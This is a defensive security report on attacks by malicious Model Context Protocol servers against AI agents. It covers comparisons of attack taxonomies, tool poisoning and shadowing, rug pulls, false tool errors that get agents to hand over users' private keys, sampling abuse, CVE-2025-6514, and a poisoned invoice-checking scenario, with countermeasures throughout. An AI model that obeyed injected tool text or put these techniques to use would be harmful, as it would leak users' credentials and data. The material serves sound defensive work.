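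However, eight campaigns are a small and skewed sample. The Oura clone and FakeGit used the same loader and may be the work of one group. Security companies are also more likely to find the kinds of attacks their tools are built to detect. Koi's software detected a change in a package's code, but a remote server that only sends harmful text provides no package to inspect. A burst of public pull requests exposed Deadbugz, and a quieter attacker with the same server might have gone unnoticed. The count supports the claim that most known cases are ordinary malware, but it isn't a measure of how common hidden injection attacks are.

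Researchers anticipated the attack in Deadbugz. Fogel recounts that in April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description to get the model to send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. Sixteen months later, someone made a public attempt to spread a server that changed its descriptions in a similar way. If hosts start to restrict what local servers' code can reach, attackers will have more reason to go through the model, which may still have access to the user's files.

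Laboratory tests of attack success usually begin with the malicious server already installed, but the people behind MIOU and the Oura clone worked hard to get the server installed in the first place. They fooled people with invented contributors, automated activity and manipulated search results. FakeGit's tricks fooled AI assistants too. A normal-looking page of installation instructions for malware misled the assistants. The page needed no hidden command, so a filter that searches for injected instructions could easily let it through.

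## Where in a server can an attack be placed?

Most attackers in the known campaigns relied on malicious code, while the Deadbugz attacker put instructions in tool descriptions. The taxonomy of Zhao and colleagues has twelve categories, numbered A1 to A12. They include one for each of these places in a server and several for places that no known attacker has used.

### Six parts, twelve categories

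The taxonomy divides the six parts of a server into 12 categories. Server metadata, configuration and initialization code are one category each. Tools, resources and prompt templates have three each, because each has metadata that describes it, code that runs when someone uses it, and output that the code returns. An attacker can tamper with any one of these and leave the others alone. For example, a weather tool could have an accurate description and return a correct forecast while its code copies the user's files.

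The possible targets are the machine, the model and the user. Zhao and colleagues say that A10 targets the user, but they do not name a target for every category, so most of the targets in this table are inferred from the attacks they describe.

| Category | What the attacker uses | Main target | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Server metadata poisoning | The server's name, description and authorization data | User and model; sometimes the machine | When the user browses, the host connects or the model reads the metadata |
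| A2: Server configuration abuse | The launch command and its settings, or the remote address | Machine | Each time the host starts the server or connects to it |
| A3: Initialization attack | The start-up code | Machine | At start-up |
| A4: Tool metadata poisoning | A tool's name, description and input format | Model | When the model reads the list of tools |
| A5: Tool code attack | The code inside a tool | Machine; sometimes the user | When the tool runs |
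| A6: Tool output attack | The text a tool returns | Model, and the user through the model's answer | After the tool has run |
| A7: Resource metadata poisoning | A resource's name, description and declared file type | User or model, depending on which one selects resources | When one of them chooses a resource |
| A8: Resource code attack | The code that fetches or creates the data | Machine; sometimes the user | When someone selects the resource |
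| A9: Resource output attack | The data itself | Model or user; sometimes the machine | When the host processes the data or adds it to the conversation |
| A10: Prompt metadata poisoning | A template's name, description and input fields | User | When the user browses or fills in templates |
| A11: Prompt code attack | The code that creates the finished text | Machine; sometimes the user | When the user fills in or inserts the template |
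| A12: Prompt output attack | The finished text | Model | When the model reads it |

The categories group attacks by their place in the server rather than by the harm they cause. Zhao and colleagues describe just over 40 variants, many of which appear in more than one category. Running malicious code appears under A3, A5, A8 and A11, and overloading the client with huge or constant messages appears under five categories. The taxonomy is therefore a good list of places to inspect, but it is not evidence of twelve separate dangers. Individual variants can also disappear while their category remains, as sampling abuse (under A5 and A8) eventually will.

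Zhao and colleagues apply the taxonomy to both local and remote servers. However, the code attacks (A3, A5, A8 and A11) matter less for a remote server because its code cannot reach the user's files directly.

### From start-up to the final answer

Zhao and colleagues also write out an agent's work as a short program and mark the attacks that can occur at each step:

1. The host reads its settings file. For a local server, it runs the launch command (A2), and the server's initialization code runs (A3). For a remote server, it connects to the address in the settings (A1, A2).
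2. The host collects the metadata of the server and of its tools, resources and prompt templates. It shows the user the metadata for the server, resources and templates (A1, A7, A10).
3. The user has a question and may attach a resource or a template to it. This runs the code behind the attachment (A8, A11) and adds the output to the question (A9, A12).
4. The user sends the question. The model reads it together with the server and tool metadata, then either answers or requests a tool (A1, A4).
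5. If the model requests a tool, the host has the server run the tool's code (A5) and adds the output to the conversation (A6). The model then reads everything again, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until it gives a final answer.

Seven of the twelve categories can take effect before the model reads anything. A2 and A3 act while the host starts. A7 and A10 can mislead the user into choosing a resource or template, and A8 and A11 act once the user has chosen it. One variant of A1, a malicious authorization address, can affect the host as it connects.

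A5 takes effect only when the model calls a tool, but the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. The model picks a tool that suits the user's question, and the tool's code does the harm.

The remaining attacks, A4, A6, A9 and A12, work mainly by getting the model to believe or follow text, as do some variants of A1 and A7. These are the attacks that a more resistant model could prevent, though not in every case. A9, for example, includes an image that exploits a bug in the host's decoder without involving the model.

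The program is simplified in that only the user selects resources. In hosts that let the model select resources, A7, A8 and A9 can also occur during steps 4 and 5, without the user doing anything after asking the original question.

It also starts too late to cover some real attacks. One of the two reverse shells in mcp-runcommand-server opened during installation, before any host had started the server. Victims of the Oura clone ran the malware themselves when they opened the download. The other campaigns are easier to place. MIOU's two servers attacked during initialization (A3), postmark-mcp copied emails in a tool's code (A5), and Deadbugz changed its tool descriptions (A4).

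None of the eight known campaigns is reported to have used a resource or a prompt template, although these account for half of the taxonomy. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why the attacks known at that time also focused on tools: every client supported tools, but some, including Cursor, did not support resources or prompt templates. An attacker who wants to reach as many hosts as possible therefore has good reason to use a tool.

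### Other ways to sort the attacks

Zhao and colleagues classify the rug pull under configuration (A2), because launch settings can turn on automatic updates. This fits a local server, but Deadbugz was a remote server that changed its own descriptions, with no update to download. Other taxonomies of the same attacks put the rug pull elsewhere because they were made for different purposes.

Hou and colleagues sort 16 threats by the type of attacker and by the stage of a server's life in which the threat originates: creation, deployment, operation or maintenance. Malicious developers account for seven threats, malicious users for four, outside attackers for two and accidental security flaws for three. The rug pull is one of the malicious developer threats. It originates at creation, when the developer declares what the server can do, but causes harm only during operation.

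This scheme suits an organization that has to decide who should check what, and when. For example, it includes outdated versions and access rights that are no longer needed, which are problems for whoever maintains a server. It is less useful for distinguishing one malicious server from another, since all seven of the malicious developer's threats originate at creation. Hou and colleagues built demonstration servers for the threats but did not measure how often the attacks succeed.

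Guo and colleagues sort 31 attacks into four classes by method:

- Direct tool injection, with 15 attacks, puts malicious content in the tool itself.
- Indirect tool injection, with three, works through outside material such as a web page or through what a tool returns.
- Malicious user attacks, with seven, include stealing access tokens and faking an installer.
- Attacks inherent to language models, with six, include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules.

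The rug pull is in the first class, because the attacker rewrites a tool's description after people have installed the tool. The list gives testers the detail they need, with separate entries for descriptions that lead an agent to add, delete, change or read a file. All of these would come under A4 in Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy. Guo and colleagues also built a toolkit in which each attack is a plug-in, though they have not implemented all 31. The list's drawback is that direct tool injection mixes harmful text with harmful code, which need different kinds of inspection. Several other entries, such as jailbreaks and hallucination, do not need a malicious server.

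The longest list comes from Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*. They went through the protocol's specification asking what an attacker could control at each point, then compared the results with existing lists of threats. They kept a threat only if someone had documented it in a laboratory or in real use. This left 38 threats, which they grouped by the kind of countermeasure each one needs:

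| Group | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | Check and clean the metadata that servers supply |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | Keep outside content separate from instructions in the host |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | Verify publishers and sign server contents; write code securely |
| Access control and logic drift | Enforce rules on what the agent may do while it runs |
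| Data theft and resource abuse | Monitor where data goes and limit usage |

The rug pull is in the third group, because a digital signature on a server's contents would reveal that they had changed. This grouping is the most practical for planning defences. Shen and colleagues also link each threat to STRIDE, a general classification of security threats, and to two lists from the software-security organization OWASP, so a company can add MCP to its existing risk reviews. The links are not always consistent. Shen and colleagues write that OWASP has no equivalent of the rug pull, but their comparison table places it under supply-chain risks in both lists.

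Shen and colleagues checked five security tools against their list of 38 threats. They write that the tools together cover at most 18, but their entries for the individual tools add up to only 10 different threats. Many of the 38 do not require a malicious server, such as users tiring of approval requests or systems keeping no record of what an agent did, so the shortfall is not purely a failure to catch malicious servers.

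Two other schemes also start from defences. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also has twelve categories, but they do not correspond to A1 to A12. It names most of them after a missing or failed safeguard, such as integrity checks or logging. *MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts attacks by where a defence should go, and finds that existing defences cover the parts of an MCP system unevenly.

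Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy is the most useful of these for malicious servers, because it covers what the developer controls and separates code from text. It has little on who should respond or how, and the *MCP-38* groups help with that.

### Attacks that use several parts

Huang and colleagues object that taxonomies treat attacks as isolated events and so miss those that combine several components of a server. They credit Zhao and colleagues with sorting attacks by component, but criticize them for treating each component as an independent place to insert harmful content. They consider it more important to trace how that content moves from one component to another through the model.

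To describe this, they define an influence path, which records where the attacker tampers with the server, what the model does as a result, and where the harm occurs. In one path, one tool's description leads the model to open a resource, and the resource's content leads it to call a second tool with particular input. The second tool's code then carries out the attack. Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy would need three labels for this (A4, A9 and A5), and the labels alone would not show that the steps depend on each other.

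Another attack splits the malicious code between two tools. The only text that connects them is a hint to use one after the other. Honest developers routinely write such hints to help the model through a task, so a reviewer who looked at the hint alone would have no reason to object to it.

Huang and colleagues systematically listed the possible attack paths. To keep the number manageable, they limited each path to at most two tools, three components with harmful content and two rounds of reasoning by the model, which gave 26 paths. They then merged paths that differed only in whether the harmful text was in a tool's description or its input format, because the model reads both together. This left 16. For their tests, they restored two of the merged paths, to check that the merging was justified, and added one path for attacks through configuration. In 13 of the resulting 19 paths, the attacker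 tampers with at least two kinds of component.

They argue that longer chains would add nothing fundamentally new, since every chain repeats the same step, in which text reaches the model, the model reasons about it, and an action follows. This is plausible within the scope of their study, but they left out attacks that involve two servers, prompt templates, and misinformation. Their paths therefore do not cover A10, A11 or A12, and cover only part of A6.

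The objection is fair, but reviewers still need the list of parts to know where to look, because Huang and colleagues build their paths from almost the same components. Reviewers also need the paths to know which combinations to look for. There is little sign so far that real attackers need elaborate chains, and one added line of code was enough in postmark-mcp.

Zhao and colleagues built a separate demonstration server for each category, but they acknowledge that the parts of a malicious server can reinforce one another. In their example, a server combines authoritative-looking metadata, distorted data from a resource and a false tool result, each making the others more believable. They also point out that a poisoned tool result stays in the conversation and can affect the model's answers to later questions. Huang and colleagues' paths follow a single question from the user, so they do not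 capture this delayed effect.

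## What can a server do through the code it runs?

A server that attacks through its code doesn't need to deceive the model. A local server can do damage on the user's machine, while a remote one is mostly limited to misusing the messages the protocol lets it send. Malicious code in a tool or a launch command worked on every host and model Huang and colleagues tested, because the hosts did not validate the code.

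### Launch settings (A2)

The arguments, working folder and environment variables in a launch configuration can each give a server more rights than it needs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the configuration uses Docker, which runs programs in containers that normally cannot access the rest of the machine. One argument makes the user's entire disk available inside the container, which gives the server administrator-level access to every file. A user who knows Docker as a safety measure might find this entry reassuring. A host could refuse to start a server whose entry exposes the whole disk, but the hosts in the study accepted this one.

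The launch command can also do the damage itself. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, one line starts a package and then sends the user's private login key to an outside address. OX Security found that the official development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a server, the kit reports an error only after the command has run, so an installation that appears to fail may still have done damage.

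The main check against such commands is the consent dialog that hosts with one-click installation must now show. Delimarsky (2025) proposed this rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* and noted that Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs. Delimarsky concedes that users may still approve a malicious command and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate. The rule covers only one-click installation, so a host need not show a dialog to users who paste the configuration into a settings file.

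Some hosts filter commands automatically. Flowise, a platform for building AI agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, but OX Security bypassed this filter in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. A filter therefore has to check a program's arguments as well as its name.

Huang and colleagues built a more thorough check. It splits the launch command into steps and marks risky parts using 425 known patterns. A language model then judges whether any step does more than install and start the server. The check concentrates on the command field, but the Docker example puts the dangerous setting in the arguments, so a host would need to apply the check to both.

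Most hosts restart registered servers automatically, so a malicious server keeps running without the scheduled tasks that the Oura clone's malware had to create. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that made this problem worse. According to Check Point's summary of the research, once a user had approved an MCP configuration, an attacker could replace its command, and Cursor would run the new command whenever the user opened the project. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or the user's local files, according to Debian's *CVE-2025-54136*, which lists the flaw as fixed in Cursor 1.3.

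A host can prevent this by storing the exact command that the user approved and asking again if it changes. This check would not catch a rug pull that changes the package behind the command but leaves the command the same.

An agent may add the malicious server entry itself. OX Security demonstrated this with the code editor Windsurf, whose agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. Text from a malicious website led the agent to add an entry, and Windsurf immediately ran the command in that entry without showing the user the change. Requiring the user's approval for every new entry, including those the agent adds, would have stopped the attack.

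For a remote server, the dangerous setting is the address, which may belong to an attacker. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hosts refuse unsafe addresses, but an attacker's new domain may look ordinary. They also suggest a list of verified servers, which is more likely to help. An encrypted connection protects against eavesdroppers but not against the server's operator.

### Start-up code (A3)

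A local server's initialization code could install a backdoor, copy private data or use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Approval dialogs for tool calls come too late to stop this code, as with MIOU's password stealer. Someone has to inspect the code before the first launch, or the host has to start the server with so few permissions that the code can do little harm.

Start-up code can also let other people connect to the server. Most local servers communicate with the host through stdio, a direct channel between two programs on the same machine. If a local server uses HTTP instead, its start-up code sets which connections it accepts. A malicious developer can make it accept connections from the whole local network, which a careless developer might also do by accident.

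A server that accepts connections only from the user's own machine is safer, but this is not always enough. The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns of DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website makes its own domain name point to the visitor's machine. The browser then treats the local server as part of that website and lets the page send requests to it.

The guidance recommends stdio for local servers, or a secret token if they use HTTP. But this advice is for server developers, and a malicious developer will ignore it. Users need protection from outside the server, such as a firewall that blocks incoming connections or a host that accepts only stdio for local servers.

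### Hidden code in tools, resources and prompt templates (A5, A8, A11)

The host and the model have access to a tool's input and result but not its code, so a correct result is no evidence that the code did only what the tool's description states.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky built a demonstration server, described on the company's research site, Securelist, and ran it on a test machine. Its three tools for software developers analyzed a project's structure, checked its settings and suggested improvements. All three also ran the same hidden data collector, disguised in the code as a way to gather project statistics.

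The collector searched the project and other folders for passwords, login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied up to the first 100 KB of each file and sent the data out disguised as traffic to GitHub. It also gave the three tools a list of the files with the secrets removed. The tools used this list to produce plausible advice, which was all the user saw in Cursor.

A network sensor exposed the server by flagging a request to an address that resembled GitHub's. The researchers decoded the request and found a database password and an access key from their test project. To prevent such theft, they recommend running servers in containers or virtual machines that can access only the folders they need. They also recommend logging every prompt and response, but those logs would have contained nothing unusual here because the theft took place entirely in the server's code.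 Monitoring files and network traffic is more relevant to this kind of attack.

A malicious developer can put the same kind of code behind a resource or a prompt template. Resources are supposed to supply data without side effects, but the protocol cannot stop the code that fetches the data from doing other things. The same restrictions on file and network access would limit all three attacks.

Resource and template code can also mislead the user through autocompletion. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a resource fetches web pages and suggests addresses as the user types. It lists a misspelled Wikipedia address first, and a user who accepts it gets a page from the attacker's site. A template's suggestions become part of the text the model receives, so a bad suggestion can alter the user's question. A host could reduce the risk by showing the completed text in full and asking the user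 to check it.

A tool's code can use elicitation to trick the user more directly. A restaurant-booking server might announce a lottery for a free meal and ask for a government ID number to claim the prize. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hosts check outgoing messages for personal data, which could catch the ID number in the user's reply. It would be harder to catch a request for something the service might really need, such as a phone number.

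Zhao and colleagues also list tools that open a resource on the same server without the user having selected it. This is a weaker concern because the same developer writes the tool and the resource, and could have the tool read the data directly. So a host that asks for approval before using resources cannot rely on that approval to protect the data behind them.

### What changes when the server is remote

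Restricting local programs' access to files does nothing against a remote server, because its code runs on another machine. If a user asks a remote server to summarize a contract, the server's operator can keep a copy, and nothing on the user's machine will record that. Only a check on the data leaving the host could stop this, and it would have to distinguish documents the tool needs from those it doesn't.

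The remaining attacks in this section use messages from the server to the host, so both local and remote servers can carry them out.

### Using the model at the user's expense

A malicious server can use sampling to make the user's model do unrelated work, such as writing advertisements for the attacker while the user thinks the model is writing a poem.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on an unnamed coding assistant. Its server offered a tool that summarized code by sending it to the model through sampling. The server added a hidden request for a fictional story, so the model produced a summary and roughly 1,000 extra words. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the story never appeared in the chat. A user would have had to open the server's raw output to find it.

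Unit 42 notes that other hosts may show the full text. A thousand words cost little, so an attacker would need many users or frequent requests to gain much. A host can prevent most of the loss by limiting the length and number of sampling requests and showing each one to the user for approval.

In another of Unit 42's tests, a hidden sampling request led the model to call a tool that wrote a file to the user's disk. This adds little to what a local server can do, since its own code could write the file, but a remote server could reach the disk this way if the user had also installed a local server for managing files. Requiring approval for every tool call that results from sampling would let the user refuse.

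Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises developers to replace the deprecated sampling feature by having their servers contact a model provider directly, in which case the developer would normally pay for the generated text. But sampling still works unchanged in connections that use the November 2025 specification or an earlier one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the Python development kit. Under the July 2026 version, sampling requests travel inside the server's replies but reach the same code in the client, according to the same documentation. Hosts that still support sampling therefore need the same limits as before.

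### Flooding the client

Servers can send the client log entries, progress reports and notices that their tools have changed. A malicious server can send so many of these messages, or such large ones, that the host slows down or stops responding. An enormous tool result or resource can have the same effect. The attacker gains little beyond the disruption.

The July 2026 specification closes some of these channels. Servers may send log messages only for requests in which the client asked for them, and may send notices about changed tools only if the client has opted in. It also removes the "ping" message, which checked whether the other side was still responding. An attacker who follows the protocol, as Zhao and colleagues assume, has fewer ways to flood a client, though progress reports remain available. An attacker who breaks the protocol can still send any of these messages. The reliable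 defense is for the client to limit the size and rate of everything it accepts and to disconnect a server that exceeds the limits.

### Harmful files (A9)

A resource can return an image, a PDF or another binary file. The server sends the file encoded, with a label stating its type, and the host decodes it and passes it to the software that handles that type. If this software has a bug, a specially made file could exploit it and take over the host. Zhao and colleagues describe this attack as possible but do not name a host with such a bug.

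An attacker can falsely label a file to send it to the wrong software, which then crashes, or to avoid a security check that applies only to certain file types. A host should compare the label with the file's actual contents before opening it. This would not stop a correctly labelled image that exploits a bug in the image decoder. Installing security updates promptly would help if the bug is known, and opening files in a separate process with few rights would limit the damage if it isn't.

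### Malicious login addresses (A1)

When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client a web address to open. This address is part of the server's authorization metadata, and the server's developer can set it to anything. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (July 2025) showed that a malicious server could use this address to run commands on the user's machine.

The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, a small program that connects hosts to remote servers when the hosts can only communicate with local ones. Its npm package had more than 437,000 downloads by then, according to BeyondMachines. The attack worked as follows:

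1. The user added mcp-remote to the host's settings, along with the address of the attacker's server.
2. When the host started, mcp-remote contacted the server, which replied that the user had to log in.
3. The program asked for the login address, and the server returned a specially written one.
4. To open the address in a browser on Windows, mcp-remote passed it to PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands. PowerShell treated part of the address as a command and ran it.

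JFrog could run any command this way on Windows, but on macOS and Linux it could only start programs, with limited control over what they did. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation at publication.

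This case is an exception to the rule that a remote server cannot touch the user's files directly. The server's code stayed on the attacker's machine, but a trusted program on the user's machine ran the attacker's command. The model was not involved, and the user did not have to enter a password or approve a tool call.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now contains two rules that would have stopped the attack. Clients must accept only web addresses for logins, and they must not open them with a command shell such as PowerShell. The second rule is essential because JFrog also started a program using an address that began like an ordinary web address, which a client that checked only the beginning would have accepted.

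A malicious server can also supply an address inside the user's private network. The client may be able to reach machines there that the attacker cannot, including the service that gives cloud computers their credentials. If the client fetches the address and includes details of the response in an error message, the attacker may receive them. The guidance recommends that clients require encrypted connections, block private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

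The July 2026 specification adds a rule that a client must record which authorization server issued its stored credentials and must never use them with a different one. A malicious MCP server therefore cannot collect those credentials by directing the client to a new login service.

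## What can a server do through the text it sends?

A server can attack through text even if the user's software has no flaws, as long as the model relies on false statements or follows instructions in that text. The model has no way to check a tool's description. According to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security blog, Claude collects the tool definitions each time it starts and inserts them into the system prompt. The host's developers use the system prompt to tell the model how to behave, so a stranger's tool description can end up beside their instructions.

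Guo and colleagues found that agents could often read or change files without asking the user, but usually needed approval to run code. An attacker who wants a password file may therefore have more success getting the agent to read the file than getting it to run a program.

The programmer Simon Willison describes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate rights to do something they have no right to do themselves. Here the program is the agent, which can open the user's files and send the user's email.

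### How researchers discovered tool poisoning

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company's researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. In the tool's description, they told the model to read the user's private login key and MCP settings, which often contain passwords for other services. The model did this, then put both into an extra input field and distracted the user with an explanation of the mathematics, as the description also instructed. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

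In a second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. This time they wrote in the calculator's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor's agent sent every message there, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't need to call the calculator, so the user may see only a trusted tool being used.

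Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that MCP relies on the user's consent before each tool call, but a tool's description reaches the model as soon as the host connects. In one description, the security company's researchers made up an operating system on which every command needed a particular prefix. The prefix actually opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other hosts they tested followed the instruction when they used other tools.

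A user who read the approval request would have seen the prefix. But people often ask an assistant for help with commands they don't understand, as Trail of Bits points out, and some let the host run commands without asking.

These demonstrations all used the description field. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, a study for the security company CyberArk, tried other parts of a tool's definition in Cursor:

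- **An input's data type.** Cursor rejected the tool because the type was invalid.
- **The list of required inputs.** The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the resulting call because it contained an unknown input.
- **An extra field that the format does not include.** Cursor accepted the tool, and the model followed the instruction.
- **An input's name.** The name alone suggested that the user's private login key belonged there, and the model acted on it.

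A host could stop the first three by refusing any definition that departs from the standard format. The fourth is harder to stop because the definition is valid and contains no explicit instructions. A scanner would have to determine whether a calculator needs a login key.

### False names and descriptions (A1, A4, A7, A10)

In Zhao and colleagues' PayPal example, a model connected to both the real PayPal server and an impostor named "official-paypal-server" may mistake the impostor for the real one and send it requests meant for PayPal.

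Honest publishers cause the same confusion. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes two PyPI packages, slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2, that existed when Slack had no official server. Such a package may be harmless, but its name doesn't show who wrote it. A host could display the publisher's verified domain or GitHub account next to the name, since the official registry already checks these.

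An attacker can do more with the metadata of individual tools (A4). The simplest trick is to exaggerate how useful a tool is so that the model picks it more often. A developer might do this for purely commercial reasons.

An attacker can also copy the name and description of a trusted tool to receive requests meant for it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attacker writes in a fake email tool's description that the original is no longer available. Labelling each tool with its server's name would make the copy easier to spot, but the label helps little if that name is fake too.

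A tool description can also lead the model to hand over more data than a task needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. The model might fill this in from something the user mentioned earlier. A filter for personal data would detect the health information but couldn't easily determine whether the restaurant needs it.

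In their "security check" example, the attacker describes a tool as a security check that the model must run after every other tool, with the other tool's output as its input. If the user asks an honest server for a bank balance, the model passes the result to the "security check", which gives the attacker a copy. The user still gets the correct balance. A host could prevent this by blocking the transfer of one server's output to another unless the user's task requires it, but many legitimate tasks do, such as looking up an address and then booking a taxi.

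*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test from November 2025, by a different group from the Huang and colleagues who traced attack paths. Their tool claimed priority over all other servers and asked to run before any other tool. It recorded which tool the model was about to use and what the user had asked for. In Cursor, the model called it automatically each time. Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code did not let it run unasked.

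Resources (A7) can also carry false claims. A server might advertise free access to financial data from the Bloomberg Terminal, which normally costs money, or offer free films in return for a phone number. The developer can give a resource a high priority or a recent modification date to make it look important and up to date. The protocol doesn't check these claims against the data.

False metadata for a prompt template (A10) is ordinary social engineering. The input fields are the main danger, because each can have a description that encourages the user to reveal something. Zhao and colleagues' demonstration server got Claude Desktop to display a form asking for sensitive information that the template didn't need. A host can show who wrote the form, but the user has to decide whether the request is reasonable.

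### Misleading results (A6, A9, A12)

A reviewer can read a tool's description before anyone uses the tool, but the results don't exist until the tool runs, and the server can return something different each time.

In Zhao and colleagues' memo example, the user asks the agent to save a memo. The tool saves it, but the text it returns includes an instruction to email the memo to an outside address, which the agent can do if it has access to an email tool. The memo tool already had the memo, so on an unrestricted machine its own code could have sent it without involving the model. Using the agent's email tool is more useful to an attacker when the server has no network access, or when the attacker wants something from the conversation that the memo tool never received.

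Kosman built a calculator that extracts data with a false error message. When the model calls it to add two numbers, it returns an error saying that it needs the contents of the user's private login key to continue. The model treats the error as a problem to solve, reads the key with another server's file tool and calls the calculator again with the key included. The calculator then returns the correct sum.

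In a second version, a weather tool passed on the reply of an outside weather service that the attacker controlled. The false error came from that service, so a reviewer of the MCP server's code would have found nothing wrong. The attacker could also avoid detection during testing by waiting until the tool was in regular use before sending any false errors. Kosman recommends watching for tools that ask for files or secrets, and for unexpected tool calls straight after an error. An error that asks for a missing date is normal, so the check has to depend on what the tool requests.

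Some results do harm without leading to another tool call. An investment tool might give accurate analyses for a long time and then urge the user to buy a particular stock. Zhao and colleagues argue that false information is more persuasive when it comes through a model the user trusts. Approval requests don't help, because the agent takes no further action. To catch this, the user would have to compare the advice with another source.

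A tool's result can also contain a phishing link. Developers train models not to write scam messages, but a model may pass on a link that appears to come from a legitimate tool. The host's interface affects how easily the user can spot it. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested this by putting an instruction in a tool's description. Cursor produced a link whose label hid its destination. Continue did the same, but showed the real address when the user hovered over the link. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which run in a text terminal, couldn't produce the disguised link.

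Resource output (A9) can mislead the model in the same ways. In Zhao and colleagues' system-log example, the server returns the real contents of a log file and adds a note that any security problems in it have already been resolved. If the user asks whether something is wrong with the system, the model may answer no. The note contains no command, so a filter that looks only for commands could miss it. The host could avoid the note by reading the log file directly, but then the user wouldn't need the server.

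An attacker can also alter the data itself. A resource that retrieves investment recommendations from the research company Morningstar could add stocks that Morningstar never mentioned. Or the data may have nothing to do with the resource's description. For example, a resource described as providing example code could return a malicious program.

A model is especially likely to follow the finished text of a prompt template (A12) because the user chose to insert it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a code review template ends with an instruction to approve the code whatever its quality. Another adds an unrelated task, such as emailing a stranger all the information the model has about the user. The best defence is for the host to display the whole text before sending it. This works well for a short template, but a user could easily miss the last line of one that fills several screens.

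### Forms and suggestions that deceive the user

A server can also question the user through elicitation, as in the false lottery that asks for a government ID number. In June 2025, the protocol's specification barred servers from requesting any "sensitive information" this way. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the current specification, is more detailed. It bars servers from using forms to request sensitive information, which it defines as secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, such as passwords, access keys and payment credentials. The ban therefore covers less than it may seem to, since requests for names, email addresses and similar details are left to the server's discretion.

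An ID number is neither a password nor a simple contact detail, so the lottery form might not break the rule. A malicious developer could ignore the rule anyway, so the requirements for clients are more useful. Clients must show which server sent the request and let the user edit the answers or decline. A user who sees that a restaurant server requested an ID number at least knows which server to distrust.

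To collect a password or payment details, a server must send the user to a web page. The client must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user types. This keeps passwords out of the conversation but also prevents the host from checking what the user gives away. The protection depends on the user recognizing a false address. The specification recommends that clients highlight the domain and warn about suspicious characters, which should help.

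Since July 2026, servers can ask the user these questions only while handling a request from the client. The login-software company Descope notes that this was previously a recommendation, and that every prompt now traces back to something the user started. The change wouldn't stop the lottery, which appears while the user is booking a table. The security company Akamai agrees that unsolicited prompts are gone but warns that the interactive interfaces servers can now supply create new opportunities for phishing.

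The rules for web addresses in elicitation would also help against misleading autocompletion, such as the misspelled Wikipedia address. A host could highlight the domain in each suggested address and warn about domains that closely resemble well-known ones.

### A poisoned invoice tool, step by step

Microsoft (2026) describes how several of these weaknesses could combine. In its example, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to the company's database of approved suppliers, to its email and to an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server without a separate security review.

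Later, the server's developer changes the checking tool's description to instruct the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarize them and attach the summary to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier.

| Step | What the analyst sees | What the model sees | Where a check could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the description | Nothing; the tool's name and summary stay the same | The new description, once the agent loads it | Compare it with the approved version and block the tool until someone reviews the change |
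| The analyst asks about a supplier | The question | The question and the hidden instructions | Scan the description before the model reads it |
| The agent collects the invoices | No sign of it | Thirty unpaid invoices | Ask the analyst to approve access to records the question doesn't require |
| The agent calls the checking tool | No sign of the summary | The request it has written, with the summary attached | Inspect the outgoing data and block the summary |
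| The server replies and keeps the summary | A normal answer | A normal result | Search the logs for unusual transfers, though the data has already gone |

Each action in this example is permitted on its own. The company has approved the server, the database query uses the analyst's own rights, and the agent is supposed to send data to the checking tool. A security system that examines one action at a time might therefore raise no alarm.

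Comparing the description with the approved version looks like the most dependable of these checks, because it can detect a change without having to recognize an attack. But honest developers change descriptions too, so someone has to read the new text. The comparison would also miss a description that was already malicious when the team approved it.

The outgoing data is harder to judge because the checking tool needs some supplier information to work. A ban on all financial data would make the tool useless. A stricter rule could allow only the input fields in the tool's approved version. This would block a newly added field, but an attacker could put the summary in an existing one.

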